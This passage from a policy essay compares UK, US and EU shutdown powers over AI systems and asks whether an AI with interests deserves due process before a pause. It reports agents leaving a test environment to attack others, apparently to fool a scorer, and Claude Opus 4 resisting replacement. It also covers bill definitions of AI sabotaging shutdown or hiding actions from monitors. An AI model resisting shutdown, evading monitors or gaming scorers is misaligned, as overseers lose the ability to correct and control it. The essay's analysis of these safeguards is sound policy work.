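| Restart | Incident report and repairs; who approves them **left out** | **Left out** | No procedure, though the aim is compliance | The Commission can accept binding commitments; otherwise **left out** |

The UK clause would let ministers create a shutdown power by regulation, so they would write many of the missing rules. Clement-Jones has tried to remove other provisions of the same Bill that let ministers alter its safeguards by regulation, so it is odd that his own clause leaves them so much to decide.

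The UK trigger is easy to meet once an attack has begun. A minister needs reasonable grounds to believe that someone or something has compromised an important network, that an AI system caused or contributed to this, and that the result poses a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk includes a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services. A model that wrote one email in a long criminal operation has arguably contributed to it. The clause doesn't require the minister to show that switching off the model would help.

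The provision on reasons is also badly drafted. Sobel's clause gives the minister separate enforcement powers to use against an operator that the minister believes has broken the rules or is about to. The minister has to give the operator written reasons and mention its right to go to the High Court only after using those powers, and does not have to do either for an operator that obeys the original order. The Lords version has wrong cross-references, so the duty to give reasons refers to the subsection on prison sentences. Computer Weekly reported that operators would get as much notice as possible, but the clause only requires notice of action that the minister has already taken.

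British courts could fill some of these gaps. An operator could seek judicial review, and the Bank Mellat ruling suggests that judges would expect the minister to hear from the operator before acting, if there was time. But an explicit right would protect a company better, because the company could invoke it as soon as a shutdown order arrived instead of having to argue for it afterwards.

The government has proposed such limits for a different power. Its proposal, in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to Be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), would let a minister order essential services to stop using a supplier that threatens national security. The minister would have to consider the order necessary and proportionate, consult the service and the supplier where practicable, and give reasons. There are exceptions for national security, and the minister could forbid a recipient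 to reveal that the order exists. Sobel's clause has none of these limits, but it would require the minister to tell Parliament about a shutdown.

Clement-Jones proposed a milder power in a separate clause. It would let Britain's AI Security Institute set safety standards for certain frontier models and suspend or restrict models that fail them. The institute would have to consider proportionality, and ministers would write the rules on notice and appeals. This would add an option short of a shutdown, but Parliament could adopt the last-resort clause without it.

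### The American trigger

Under the US bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security may act only after determining that a covered incident has occurred. There are four kinds:

- An AI system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down, or something else does.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, killing at least ten people or causing at least $100 million of economic damage.
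- It hides an ability, intention or action from a system that monitors it or can shut it down.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The Secretary can act on ordinary damage only late, after ten deaths or $100 million in losses. Concealment may allow earlier action, because a model that hides even one trivial action from a monitor meets the definition without hurting anyone. The bill excludes testing, so OpenAI could have argued that it didn't cover the July attack, which began in a test. However, the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs.

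Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, described the bill as a power over models that pose a catastrophic risk, and summed it up as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". That would be a better law than the one he drafted, which requires an order to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident but doesn't require the Secretary to show that milder measures would fail. The draft lists milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one ability or moving its users to an earlier version. The Secretary must consider these, and harm to critical infrastructure, when writing the general rules on what companies must be able to do, but has no such duty when giving an order.

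A company that receives an order has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company may also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. If it disobeys the order, it risks a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, but only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The bill provides no hearing before a shutdown, which may do the company far more damage than a fine.

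The bill applies only to the few companies that offer a model that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, or a system built on one, and that earned at least $500 million from that model or system in the previous year. Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer interviewed for TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, expected the bill to cover the main developers and the first companies to build on their models. An ordinary business that uses a chatbot would not need its own kill switch.

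### The European sequence

Under the AI Act, a national authority that has sufficient reason to think an AI system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights must first evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If it finds a breach, it gives the company at most fifteen working days to correct or withdraw the system. The authority imposes provisional measures only if the company fails to do so. Article 80 adds a similar route for systems whose makers have wrongly classed them as not high-risk.

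The authority must then notify the Commission and the other EU countries. If nobody objects within three months, the law treats the measure as justified. If another country objects, or the Commission thinks the measure breaks EU law, the Commission decides the matter within six months of the notification. The other countries must then follow the measure if it is justified, and the authority must withdraw it if it isn't. (The periods are shorter for banned uses of AI.)

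Article 93 of the EU AI Act covers AI models themselves rather than products built on them. It lets the Commission ask a company to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the company and make any commitments the company offers binding. If the company refuses a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

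The best rule in the three designs comes from an older EU regulation on product safety checks, which the AI Act applies to both procedures. An authority must give a company at least ten working days to be heard before it acts. If the case is too urgent for that, the authority must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.

### A night at the power grid

Suppose at 2 a.m. circuit breakers open across a regional power grid in response to commands that none of the grid's engineers sent. By 4 a.m. the engineers have traced the commands to a data centre where an AI company runs a large model. Six hospitals keep their patient records and drug charts on other servers in the same building. Investigators think there is an even chance the model is carrying out the attack.

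If it is, suppose that the attack does 1,000 units of harm an hour. Here is the decision rule with invented numbers.

| Measure | Share of harm prevented | Cost to innocent parties per hour | Difference at p = 0.5 | Difference at p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the suspect accounts | 60% | 5 | +295 | +7 |
| Stop the model | 95% | 40 | +435 | −21 |
| Shut down the data centre | 100% | 600 | −100 | −580 |

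At 4 a.m. the best order is to stop the model. Shutting down the building would be worse, even if the model were certainly guilty, because it would prevent only 5% more of the harm and would cut off six hospitals. That would make sense only if the company had lost control of the model, no smaller measure worked, and the probability that the model was guilty was above 0.6.

If investigators discover at 8 a.m. on Wednesday that an intruder has been relaying commands through a hijacked server unconnected to the model, the probability drops to 0.02 and an order to stop the model should end. The blackout has been costing $5 million an hour.

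| Hours since the attack began | UK clause | US bill | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The minister can order the model or the whole building shut | The Secretary can't yet show that a covered incident has occurred | An authority can begin an evaluation |
| 4 | The company offers to suspend suspect accounts; the minister can agree, but the clause has no such order | The company can suspend them voluntarily | The company can suspend them voluntarily |
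| 20 | The order continues | Damage reaches $100 million, and the Secretary orders the company to stop the model | The evaluation continues, unless the authority uses urgent powers |
| 30 | The evidence against the model collapses; nothing requires the minister to look again | The company asks for reconsideration | After any urgent measure, the authority must hear the company and review it |
| 150 | The order continues | The Secretary's time to answer runs out, and silence keeps the model off | A prompt review should be over |
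| 170 | The minister must have reported to Parliament by now | The company waits for the D.C. Circuit | If the measure stays, other countries have three months to object |

The British minister can act eighteen hours before the American Secretary, but the British clause doesn't require the minister to check who else uses a building full of servers before shutting it down. A frightened official could therefore lawfully shut down a building that hospitals also rely on. The US bill protects the hospitals by accident, because it applies to companies that offer AI models, and the owner of such a building usually doesn't offer any.

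The American Secretary would also have trouble proving that the blackout is a covered incident. A blackout that costs $100 million qualifies only if the model caused it, and at hour 20 the evidence is still evenly balanced. The bill doesn't specify how sure the Secretary must be. The Secretary might be able to act sooner by calling the attack a loss-of-control scenario, but that depends on whether a criminal customer instructed the model, which nobody knows at 4 a.m. The company isn't required to help quickly either, since it has fifteen days to report a covered incident.

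The AI Act's ordinary procedure is too slow for the first night of an attack. A national authority would first have to find a breach, and it is hard to know which rule a company has broken when someone uses its model to attack a power grid. The older regulation lets authorities act faster when a product presents a serious risk. In practice, officials would probably use the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, which lets them give a data centre operator binding instructions to stop an incident. Britain's Bill also contains a power to give directions for national security, so Sobel's clause may matter more for requiring companies to prepare and practise for an attack than for stopping one.

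By Wednesday morning the European company is in the best position, because in Europe somebody has to review an urgent measure. Everywhere else, the model stays off if officials do nothing. Even in Europe, a measure that survives the first review counts as justified if no country or Commission official objects within three months.

### Ackerman's growing majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, proposed the opposite default in his 2004 article *The Emergency Constitution*. He worried that each new terrorist attack would bring harsher laws that stayed in force after the fear had passed. He accepted that a government needs unusual powers after an attack, but wanted them to lapse unless legislators renewed them by larger and larger majorities.

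Under his scheme, the president could act alone for about a week while Congress deliberated. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for two months. The next two-month extension would need 60% of legislators, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which the first extension needs a majority and later ones need 60%.

The rising threshold is meant to correct for fear. In the first week almost everyone votes yes, so requiring a majority is a weak check, though it is enough to stop a president who acts without any support. Six months later, a fifth of the legislature can end the emergency. Officials know this from the start, so they have a reason to plan for a short emergency and to avoid angering the minority whose votes they will need.

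The scheme would barely have affected most AI orders so far. The restriction on Fable 5 lasted eighteen days, so Congress would have voted on it once. But Italy's order against DeepSeek was still in force after thirteen months. It would have needed seven votes, four of them at an 80% threshold, and the data protection authority would probably have had to issue its final decision long before the last vote.

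Ackerman's scheme is poorly suited to orders against a single company, though. He was writing about powers that threaten the public at large, so legislators have a reason to care how long they last. A shutdown order falls on one developer and its customers. Blocking an 80% vote in the 435-seat House of Representatives takes 88 members. A popular company with good lobbyists might find them even if its model is dangerous, while a small or foreign company might find fewer than ten. Votes on named companies also look like trials by politicians. The US Constitution forbids Congress to punish particular people by statute, and a company would surely argue that a vote to keep its product switched off was such a punishment.

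The danger from an AI model doesn't always fade with time. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon can still do so in the seventh month. A rule meant to protect liberty shouldn't release that model because 21% of legislators have lost interest in containing it.

The rule worth keeping is that an order ends unless someone renews it. For a single model, each renewal could require stronger evidence instead of a larger majority. A minister might act for 72 hours on reasonable grounds. Extending the order by two weeks could require an independent judge to hear the company and agree, and a longer restriction could require proof that the danger is more likely real than not. In the grid example, the order would have come up for renewal at about hour 74 under the British timetable, and the minister would have had no evidence to give the judge.

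Requiring a larger majority at each successive vote suits a broader measure, such as shutting many data centres for weeks. Such an order would affect almost everyone, and whether to accept the losses is a political choice. Britain's clause involves Parliament only partly. It requires a report within seven days and a debate in each House, but it provides for no vote, so Parliament would have no way under the clause to end the shutdown.

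### A model that has already spread

A shutdown order works only on copies that someone can find and switch off. In July, OpenAI needed nine days after stopping its tests to find the last running version of the models involved, even though they were on its own machines. A model that anyone can download may be running in thousands of places. The US bill exempts operators who offer a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use, and its revenue threshold excludes most companies that run downloaded models. Sobel's clause deals with data centres, but a British minister can't directly shut down one in Texas. The Lords version may apply to foreign providers with many British users, but enforcing it would still depend on their cooperation.

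Rep. Ted Lieu's best reply, given by his office, is that advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, are already hacking other companies. An order could stop most of those models today, which is a good reason to have the power now, but also to expect less from it each year as open models improve. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, argued similarly for the British clause. He said it would help when someone uses data centres in Britain for attacks, and that a country that can't shut down AI systems on its own soil isn't sovereign over AI.

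Baroness Kidron has proposed an amendment to keep uncontrollable models from being released. Certain AI companies would have to show that their products can't evade a shutdown or copy themselves in dangerous ways, and get the AI Security Institute's approval before offering them in Britain. If this worked, it would make the last-resort power much more reliable, but passing a test can't prove that a model will never evade a shutdown.

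### A switch in the wrong hands

Anything that lets a minister turn off a data centre quickly may let a hostile government do it too. Members of Parliament had this danger in mind when they debated Sobel's clause. According to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), one MP recalled that Norway and Denmark had discovered kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China, which raised concerns about foreign control of public transport. A badly protected British shutdown system would create the same weakness in the data centres that hospitals and banks rely on.

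Sobel's clause partly addresses this by requiring secure communication channels and regular emergency exercises. The US design is safer because the company keeps the switch and the government sends an order. An attacker would then have to fool a person who can telephone Washington to check. The British regulations should work the same way, with a member of the operator's staff confirming each order, even though this adds a few minutes.

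Officials can also abuse a shutdown switch, even if nobody hacks it. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic showed that a government may punish a company while citing security, and the new power would let an official do so without stretching an old law. The US bill never requires the government to give the company its reasons, and it sets no deadline for the report to Congress. A general exemption from freedom of information law also covers what the company submits, which protects trade secrets but makes it harder for outsiders to check an order.

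Lieu answered this kind of worry by pointing to the June order, which in his view proved that without a proper law the government would act anyway, with "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies". *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) quotes him as wanting clear authority and a clear process. His is the strongest argument for any of the bills, because an official under pressure will find some power to use, and a law can at least limit it. However, his bill sets out how an order begins but leaves officials to improvise its end, as Lutnick did with his.

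Lieu also compared his bill with ordinary product recalls, including those of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but his draft lacks two of the FDA's safeguards. Before the FDA orders contaminated food off the shelves, it must normally give the company a chance to recall the food itself, and it must offer an informal hearing within two days of the order. Lieu could copy both rules. An AI company that is willing to suspend the suspect accounts at 4 a.m. should get the chance to do so, provided that the Secretary can overrule it if the attack continues.

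He cited polling in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. That shows support for having a switch, but agreeing on who may use it is harder. Bhargava saw interest in the idea from both parties but expected some opposition, because the necessary controls are costly and difficult to build and some existing systems don't have them.

### Dependence on the system that goes off

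Clement-Jones called the British power a "vital safety net", and *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported the peers' call for it in those terms. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* argued that Britain would still depend on foreign technology. If the grid operator, the hospitals and the banks all use the same American model, a justified shutdown could do nearly as much damage as the attack that prompted it. Another government could also cut off their access to the model. In the June debate, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, cited the US withdrawal of Fable 5 from foreigners as an example of this risk.

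One practical answer, included in the US draft's list of milder measures, is to move operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. A hospital with a tested backup might lose ten minutes instead of a day. This lowers c in the decision rule and makes a quick order easier to justify. Neither bill requires users to have a backup, though some data centre operators would learn from Sobel's emergency exercises how many of their customers lack one.

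### When the court rules too late

Anthropic waited 200 days for the D.C. Circuit's ruling on the Pentagon's designation, even though the case was expedited. The US bill would have the same court review shutdown orders, with no deadline for a decision. A developer could win after its customers had moved to a competitor, and the bill would give it no compensation.

A British operator might do better, since the High Court can hear urgent applications within hours and Sobel's clause would let it vary an order as well as cancel it. For instance, a judge could replace an order to shut down the building with an order to shut down the model. The court could also award compensation. But the clause mentions only the operator or AI provider as an applicant, so a hospital that had cancelled a day's surgery would need another legal route.

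A late ruling can also harm the public. If a judge suspends an order and the attack resumes, a later judgment for the government won't undo the damage. That is a reason to keep an order in force during a challenge, as the US bill does, but only for as long as a court needs to hear the evidence. If the challenge extends the order by months, the company remains bound by it because of the court's schedule, regardless of the evidence about its model.

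## Due process for an AI system that may have interests of its own

When OpenAI shut down its agents in July, hardly anyone asked whether the shutdown wronged the agents. The British and American shutdown proposals give rights of appeal only to companies. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) conclude that even if an AI system had legal rights, the state could still switch it off at once, provided that the state preserved the system and reviewed the decision fairly afterwards.

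### A disputed premise

In their paper, Alexander and Simon assume that some future AI systems might qualify as natural persons, the legal category for beings whose basic rights no state can revoke. A company is a person in a weaker sense, because the state creates it and may dissolve it. They neither claim that any current AI system qualifies as a natural person nor recommend building one that would. They write that a ban on building such systems may well be Plan A, and that their proposal is Plan B.

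Many people reject the premise that an AI system may have interests of its own. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, wrote in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026) that AI systems are not conscious and that giving them rights would make them much harder to contain. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that today's neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that even if they were, their consciousness would be the wrong kind for personhood. According to MINT Research's *AI Welfare*, some US states have already banned AI personhood. The same review cites expert estimates of at least a 4.5% chance that conscious AI existed in 2025, rising to 50% by 2050. There is no agreed test for machine consciousness, so these estimates mostly reflect the experts' uncertainty. Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*, reported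 in November that even Suleyman would consider rights if he saw evidence of consciousness.

Alexander and Simon would set a high bar for personhood. An AI might need to reason, take responsibility for its actions, keep one identity over time, have feelings or experiences, act morally and keep promises. A system that nobody could align would probably fail and have no right to a hearing. The procedure is therefore for systems that once met a test of good character and later showed signs of danger. A state that applied this test strictly could declare that a suspect system was no longer a person, and so remove the protection just when the system needed it.

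### From alarm to appeal

The proposed procedure for a system that has not yet harmed anyone works as follows:

1. Every AI person promises to report itself if it detects dangerous goals or behaviour developing. A separate monitoring AI, which is not a person, also looks for signs of risk under published rules.
2. If the risk indicators are met, the monitoring AI must suspend the AI person immediately. The paper calls this temporary quarantine, and it does not require a human to approve it.
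3. A board of humans and AI persons reviews the case. It either restores the system or keeps it inactive with its data intact.
4. An agent speaks for the AI person, which is unconscious during the review. The AI person chooses this agent in advance, and the agent may be a human or another AI. If it has not chosen one, the board appoints one. The AI person might attend in a virtual space if that is safe.
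5. The agent can appeal, and officials must review a longer suspension at set intervals. The government may have to show that no new technique could make the system safe without harming its autonomy.

If the AI person has already done serious harm, a trial follows the quarantine. The burden of proof is higher because the punishment could include deletion.

The paper suggests that the monitor could be Scientist AI, a design proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who wants it to be highly intelligent but to have few goals and few ways of affecting the world. The ability to switch off other systems would give it considerable influence, so it would be safer for Scientist AI to raise the alarm and for a simpler mechanism to cut the power.

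Alexander and Simon expect the use of predicted risk to be the most controversial part, and a calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there are 10,000 AI persons and ten are dangerous. The monitor catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others, which is about 100 systems. The board then has about 109 suspensions to review, and only about 8% of the suspended systems are dangerous.

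AI members of the board would also need to be chosen carefully. A member running on the same weights as the suspended system might share its fault and would be a poor judge of it.

### The emergency psychiatric hold

Like quarantine, involuntary psychiatric commitment restricts people who may have done nothing wrong, but it depends on a prediction about a particular person. Lippi, Campanozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Psychiatric Risk Governance Across Jurisdictions*, explain that every American state allows an emergency hold, typically of 24 to 72 hours. The usual grounds are that mental illness makes someone dangerous to themselves or others, or leaves them gravely disabled.

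In New York's psychiatric emergency units, the checks begin quickly. According to *Cross-Cultural Notions of Risk and Liberty*, a physician must examine the patient within six hours and a psychiatrist within 24. If both think the patient meets the standard, the unit can keep the patient under observation for up to 72 hours. It must then discharge the patient or use a longer-term power with its own requirements.

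In most states, a court holds a probable-cause hearing within five to seven days if the danger continues. The judge decides only whether there is a sound basis for continuing the commitment until a full hearing, usually for about 14 days. After that hearing, a court may order a longer commitment, often 90 days at first. So the state needs little evidence for the first few days and more for each extension.

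In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court decided how much evidence a state needs to commit someone indefinitely. Frank Addington had a long history of mental illness. In December 1975, he was arrested on a charge of threatening to assault his mother, who then asked a Texas court to commit him. At a six-day trial, he admitted that he was ill but disputed that he was probably dangerous, and the jury found against him.

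The justices held that the ordinary civil standard, more likely than not, was too low because it splits the risk of error evenly between the two sides, even though a person who faces confinement has much more to lose than the state. They also rejected the criminal standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt, because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that a state might never meet it. They required "clear and convincing" evidence, which Lippi and colleagues illustrate as more than 75% certainty.

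A standard of proof reflects how bad each kind of mistake is. If wrongly confining a person is three times as bad as wrongly releasing one, the break-even probability of danger is 75%, since 0.25 × 3 equals 0.75 × 1. If wrongly pausing an AI system for a week is only a tenth as bad as wrongly leaving it on, the break-even probability is about 9%. If wrongly deleting it is nine times as bad as wrongly leaving it on, the figure is 90%. A board could reasonably pause a system on evidence that would not justify confining a human, let alone deleting the system. Alexander and Simon do not say what standard their board should use.

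### Where the comparison fails

Unlike a detained person, a paused AI system doesn't experience its detention or grow older during it. Its weights can stay in storage along with its working state, which includes its current memories and unfinished tasks. If the pause was a mistake, the board can restart the system where it stopped, but a successful appeal can't restore a system once every copy has been deleted. Alexander and Simon therefore treat a pause as a limit on liberty, which states may impose with due process, and deletion as a violation of the right to go on existing.

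The claim that a paused system gives up no future opportunities goes too far. A system restarted after ten years might find that others had finished its work and that the people it knew were dead. Those who make the claim do recognise that a pause that becomes permanent is equivalent to deletion.

A pause also removes a safeguard the justices relied on in *Addington*. They tolerated some wrongful commitments partly because doctors would keep observing the patient and family and friends would keep raising concerns. Nobody can observe a system that is switched off, and it will not get better by itself. Investigators can study its records or run a copy in isolation, but if the original has rights, the copy may have them too.

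Commitment is supposed to help the patient by providing treatment in a hospital. The closest equivalent for an AI system is retraining. Alexander and Simon accept that this would be controversial because it might amount to brainwashing. If the system returns with different values, it is hard to say that the state has restored the same person.

A patient is one person, whereas a company may run thousands of copies of a model from the same weights. If the fault is in the weights, pausing one copy does very little, so the board has to decide about all of them together. A fault in one copy is good evidence about the rest, whereas San Francisco's health board knew nothing about most of the people it quarantined. It's also unclear whether the model or each running copy would be the person. The paper suggests that a robot with its own memory and no backup would be an easier case, though it would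 also be the hardest to restore if its hardware failed during the pause.

The human rules also give more weight to hearing from the person concerned. In 2025 Italy's Constitutional Court ruled the country's commitment procedure unconstitutional because it did not guarantee patients a direct hearing. A paused AI person would have to rely on its agent, who could not ask it to explain a suspicious action. The board could reduce this problem by recording the AI's answers before the pause, if the danger allowed a few minutes' delay.

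### What companies have promised to keep

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and record its preferences, though it did not promise to act on them. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

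Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users could still use the model, and Anthropic gave it a place to publish essays after it expressed an interest in writing. Anthropic did not promise the same for later models, because the cost rises with each model it keeps running. In *Model deprecations*, the company says it hopes to make past models public again at some point.

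Alexander and Simon cite Anthropic's 2025 commitment as a working example of reversible suspension. The example is partial because the commitment covers weights and the interview record but not the working state of each running copy. It would also lapse if the company closed, and no outside body enforces it. Still, storing weights is cheap compared with running a model, and it preserves the chance to correct a mistake.

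Anthropic gave a safety reason for preserving model weights, as well as a speculative welfare one. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced, and it sometimes behaved badly when it had no other way to prevent this. A credible promise of preservation might make resistance less attractive to such a system. The promise would not work on a system that is trying to finish a task, since a pause stops the task whether or not anyone keeps the weights. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been trying to fool a scorer, and a promise to store them safely would have been irrelevant to that goal.

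### Safety measures and welfare

Ordinary safety measures could wrong AI systems if those systems have interests, as Long, Sebo and Sims argued in *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025). *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) summarises the argument and gives the example of tests that deceive a model about its situation. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a set of expert forecasts, adds monitoring, shutdown and changes to a system's memory or preferences. *AI Welfare Risks* includes reinforcement learning, which developers use to train most leading models. If all these measures can wrong a system, a right to a hearing before shutdown would address only a small part of the problem.

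Bengio has the opposite worry, that giving AI systems rights "would mean we're not allowed to shut them down", as he said in an interview quoted in The Hans India's *AI Rights Debate*. This overstates the legal effect of rights, because humans have a right to life and liberty and states still detain dangerous people. But rights bring lawyers, hearings and requests for court orders, any of which could delay a shutdown. In Tech Digest's *AI showing signs of self-preservation* (2025), Jacy Reese Anthis of the Sentience Institute replies that humans cannot live safely with digital minds through "coercion and control". The institute's poll found that nearly 40% of US adults supported legal rights for sentient AI, so legislators may face the question even if Bengio is right.

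*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* gives safety researchers a reason to study welfare without settling who has rights. If a model has internal states that work like distress or satisfaction, they will affect its behaviour whether or not it consciously feels anything. This supports measuring such states, but it doesn't show that a model should get a hearing.

Another option is to avoid creating systems with interests. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) proposes AI that is provably not conscious, so that a shutdown could not wrong it. Such a system might still resist shutdown to pursue some other goal. The proposal also depends on a proof that people on both sides would accept, which is hard to provide while scientists disagree about what consciousness is.

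### When the review takes too long

A reversible pause should satisfy both sides better than deletion or a prior hearing. The monitor can act before the danger spreads, and the AI person loses little if the alarm was false. A hearing within five to seven days would have been too late to prevent the July attack. Under Alexander and Simon's procedure, the pause comes first, which largely answers Bengio's worry, provided no court can restart the system before the board has examined it.

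The case is harder when the review is slow. Suppose the monitor flags an AI person that manages deliveries for a chain of pharmacies. If left running, it has a one-in-twenty chance of doing 1,000 units of harm within two days, so the expected harm is 50 units. The board needs 30 days to find out whether it has a fault, and could then repair it. Each day of a pause does 1 unit of harm to the AI person and 4 to the pharmacies' customers.

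A 30-day pause causes 150 units of harm, three times the 50 units it is expected to prevent, so it is worth imposing only if the review takes less than ten days. Even if the pause did not harm the AI system at all, the pharmacies' customers would still lose 120 units. If the pharmacies have a backup that cuts their customers' loss to a quarter of a unit a day, the total harm over 30 days falls to 37.5 units and the pause is justified. Preserving the AI system makes the pause conflict less with its interests, but somebody also has to protect the people who depend on it.

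Human law has a severe remedy for late review. The New Hampshire Supreme Court's *Jane Doe v. Commissioner* (2021) concerned a woman certified by a psychiatrist for emergency admission on 25 August 2020. State law required a probable-cause hearing within three days, not counting Sundays and holidays. No psychiatric bed was free, so a hospital kept her in its emergency department for more than two weeks. At one point she was tenth in line among sixty people waiting for the state hospital. By the same count, her hearing took place 17 days after the certificate.

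The state argued that the three days began only when she reached the state hospital. On that reading, a shortage of beds could postpone the hearing indefinitely. The New Hampshire Supreme Court disagreed and upheld an order for her release, even though another judge had by then found probable cause to admit her.

Automatic release gives officials a strong reason to meet deadlines, but it would be reckless for an AI system that might cause a catastrophe. If a missed deadline simply left the system off, officials could let its case wait for years, because a paused system does not complain or take up needed space. The pause would then amount to deletion without anyone having ordered it. A missed deadline should instead send the case to a judge within a day, while the system stays off. The government should also have to pay for a replacement service until the review is finished, which would protect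 the pharmacies' customers and make delay expensive for the officials causing it.
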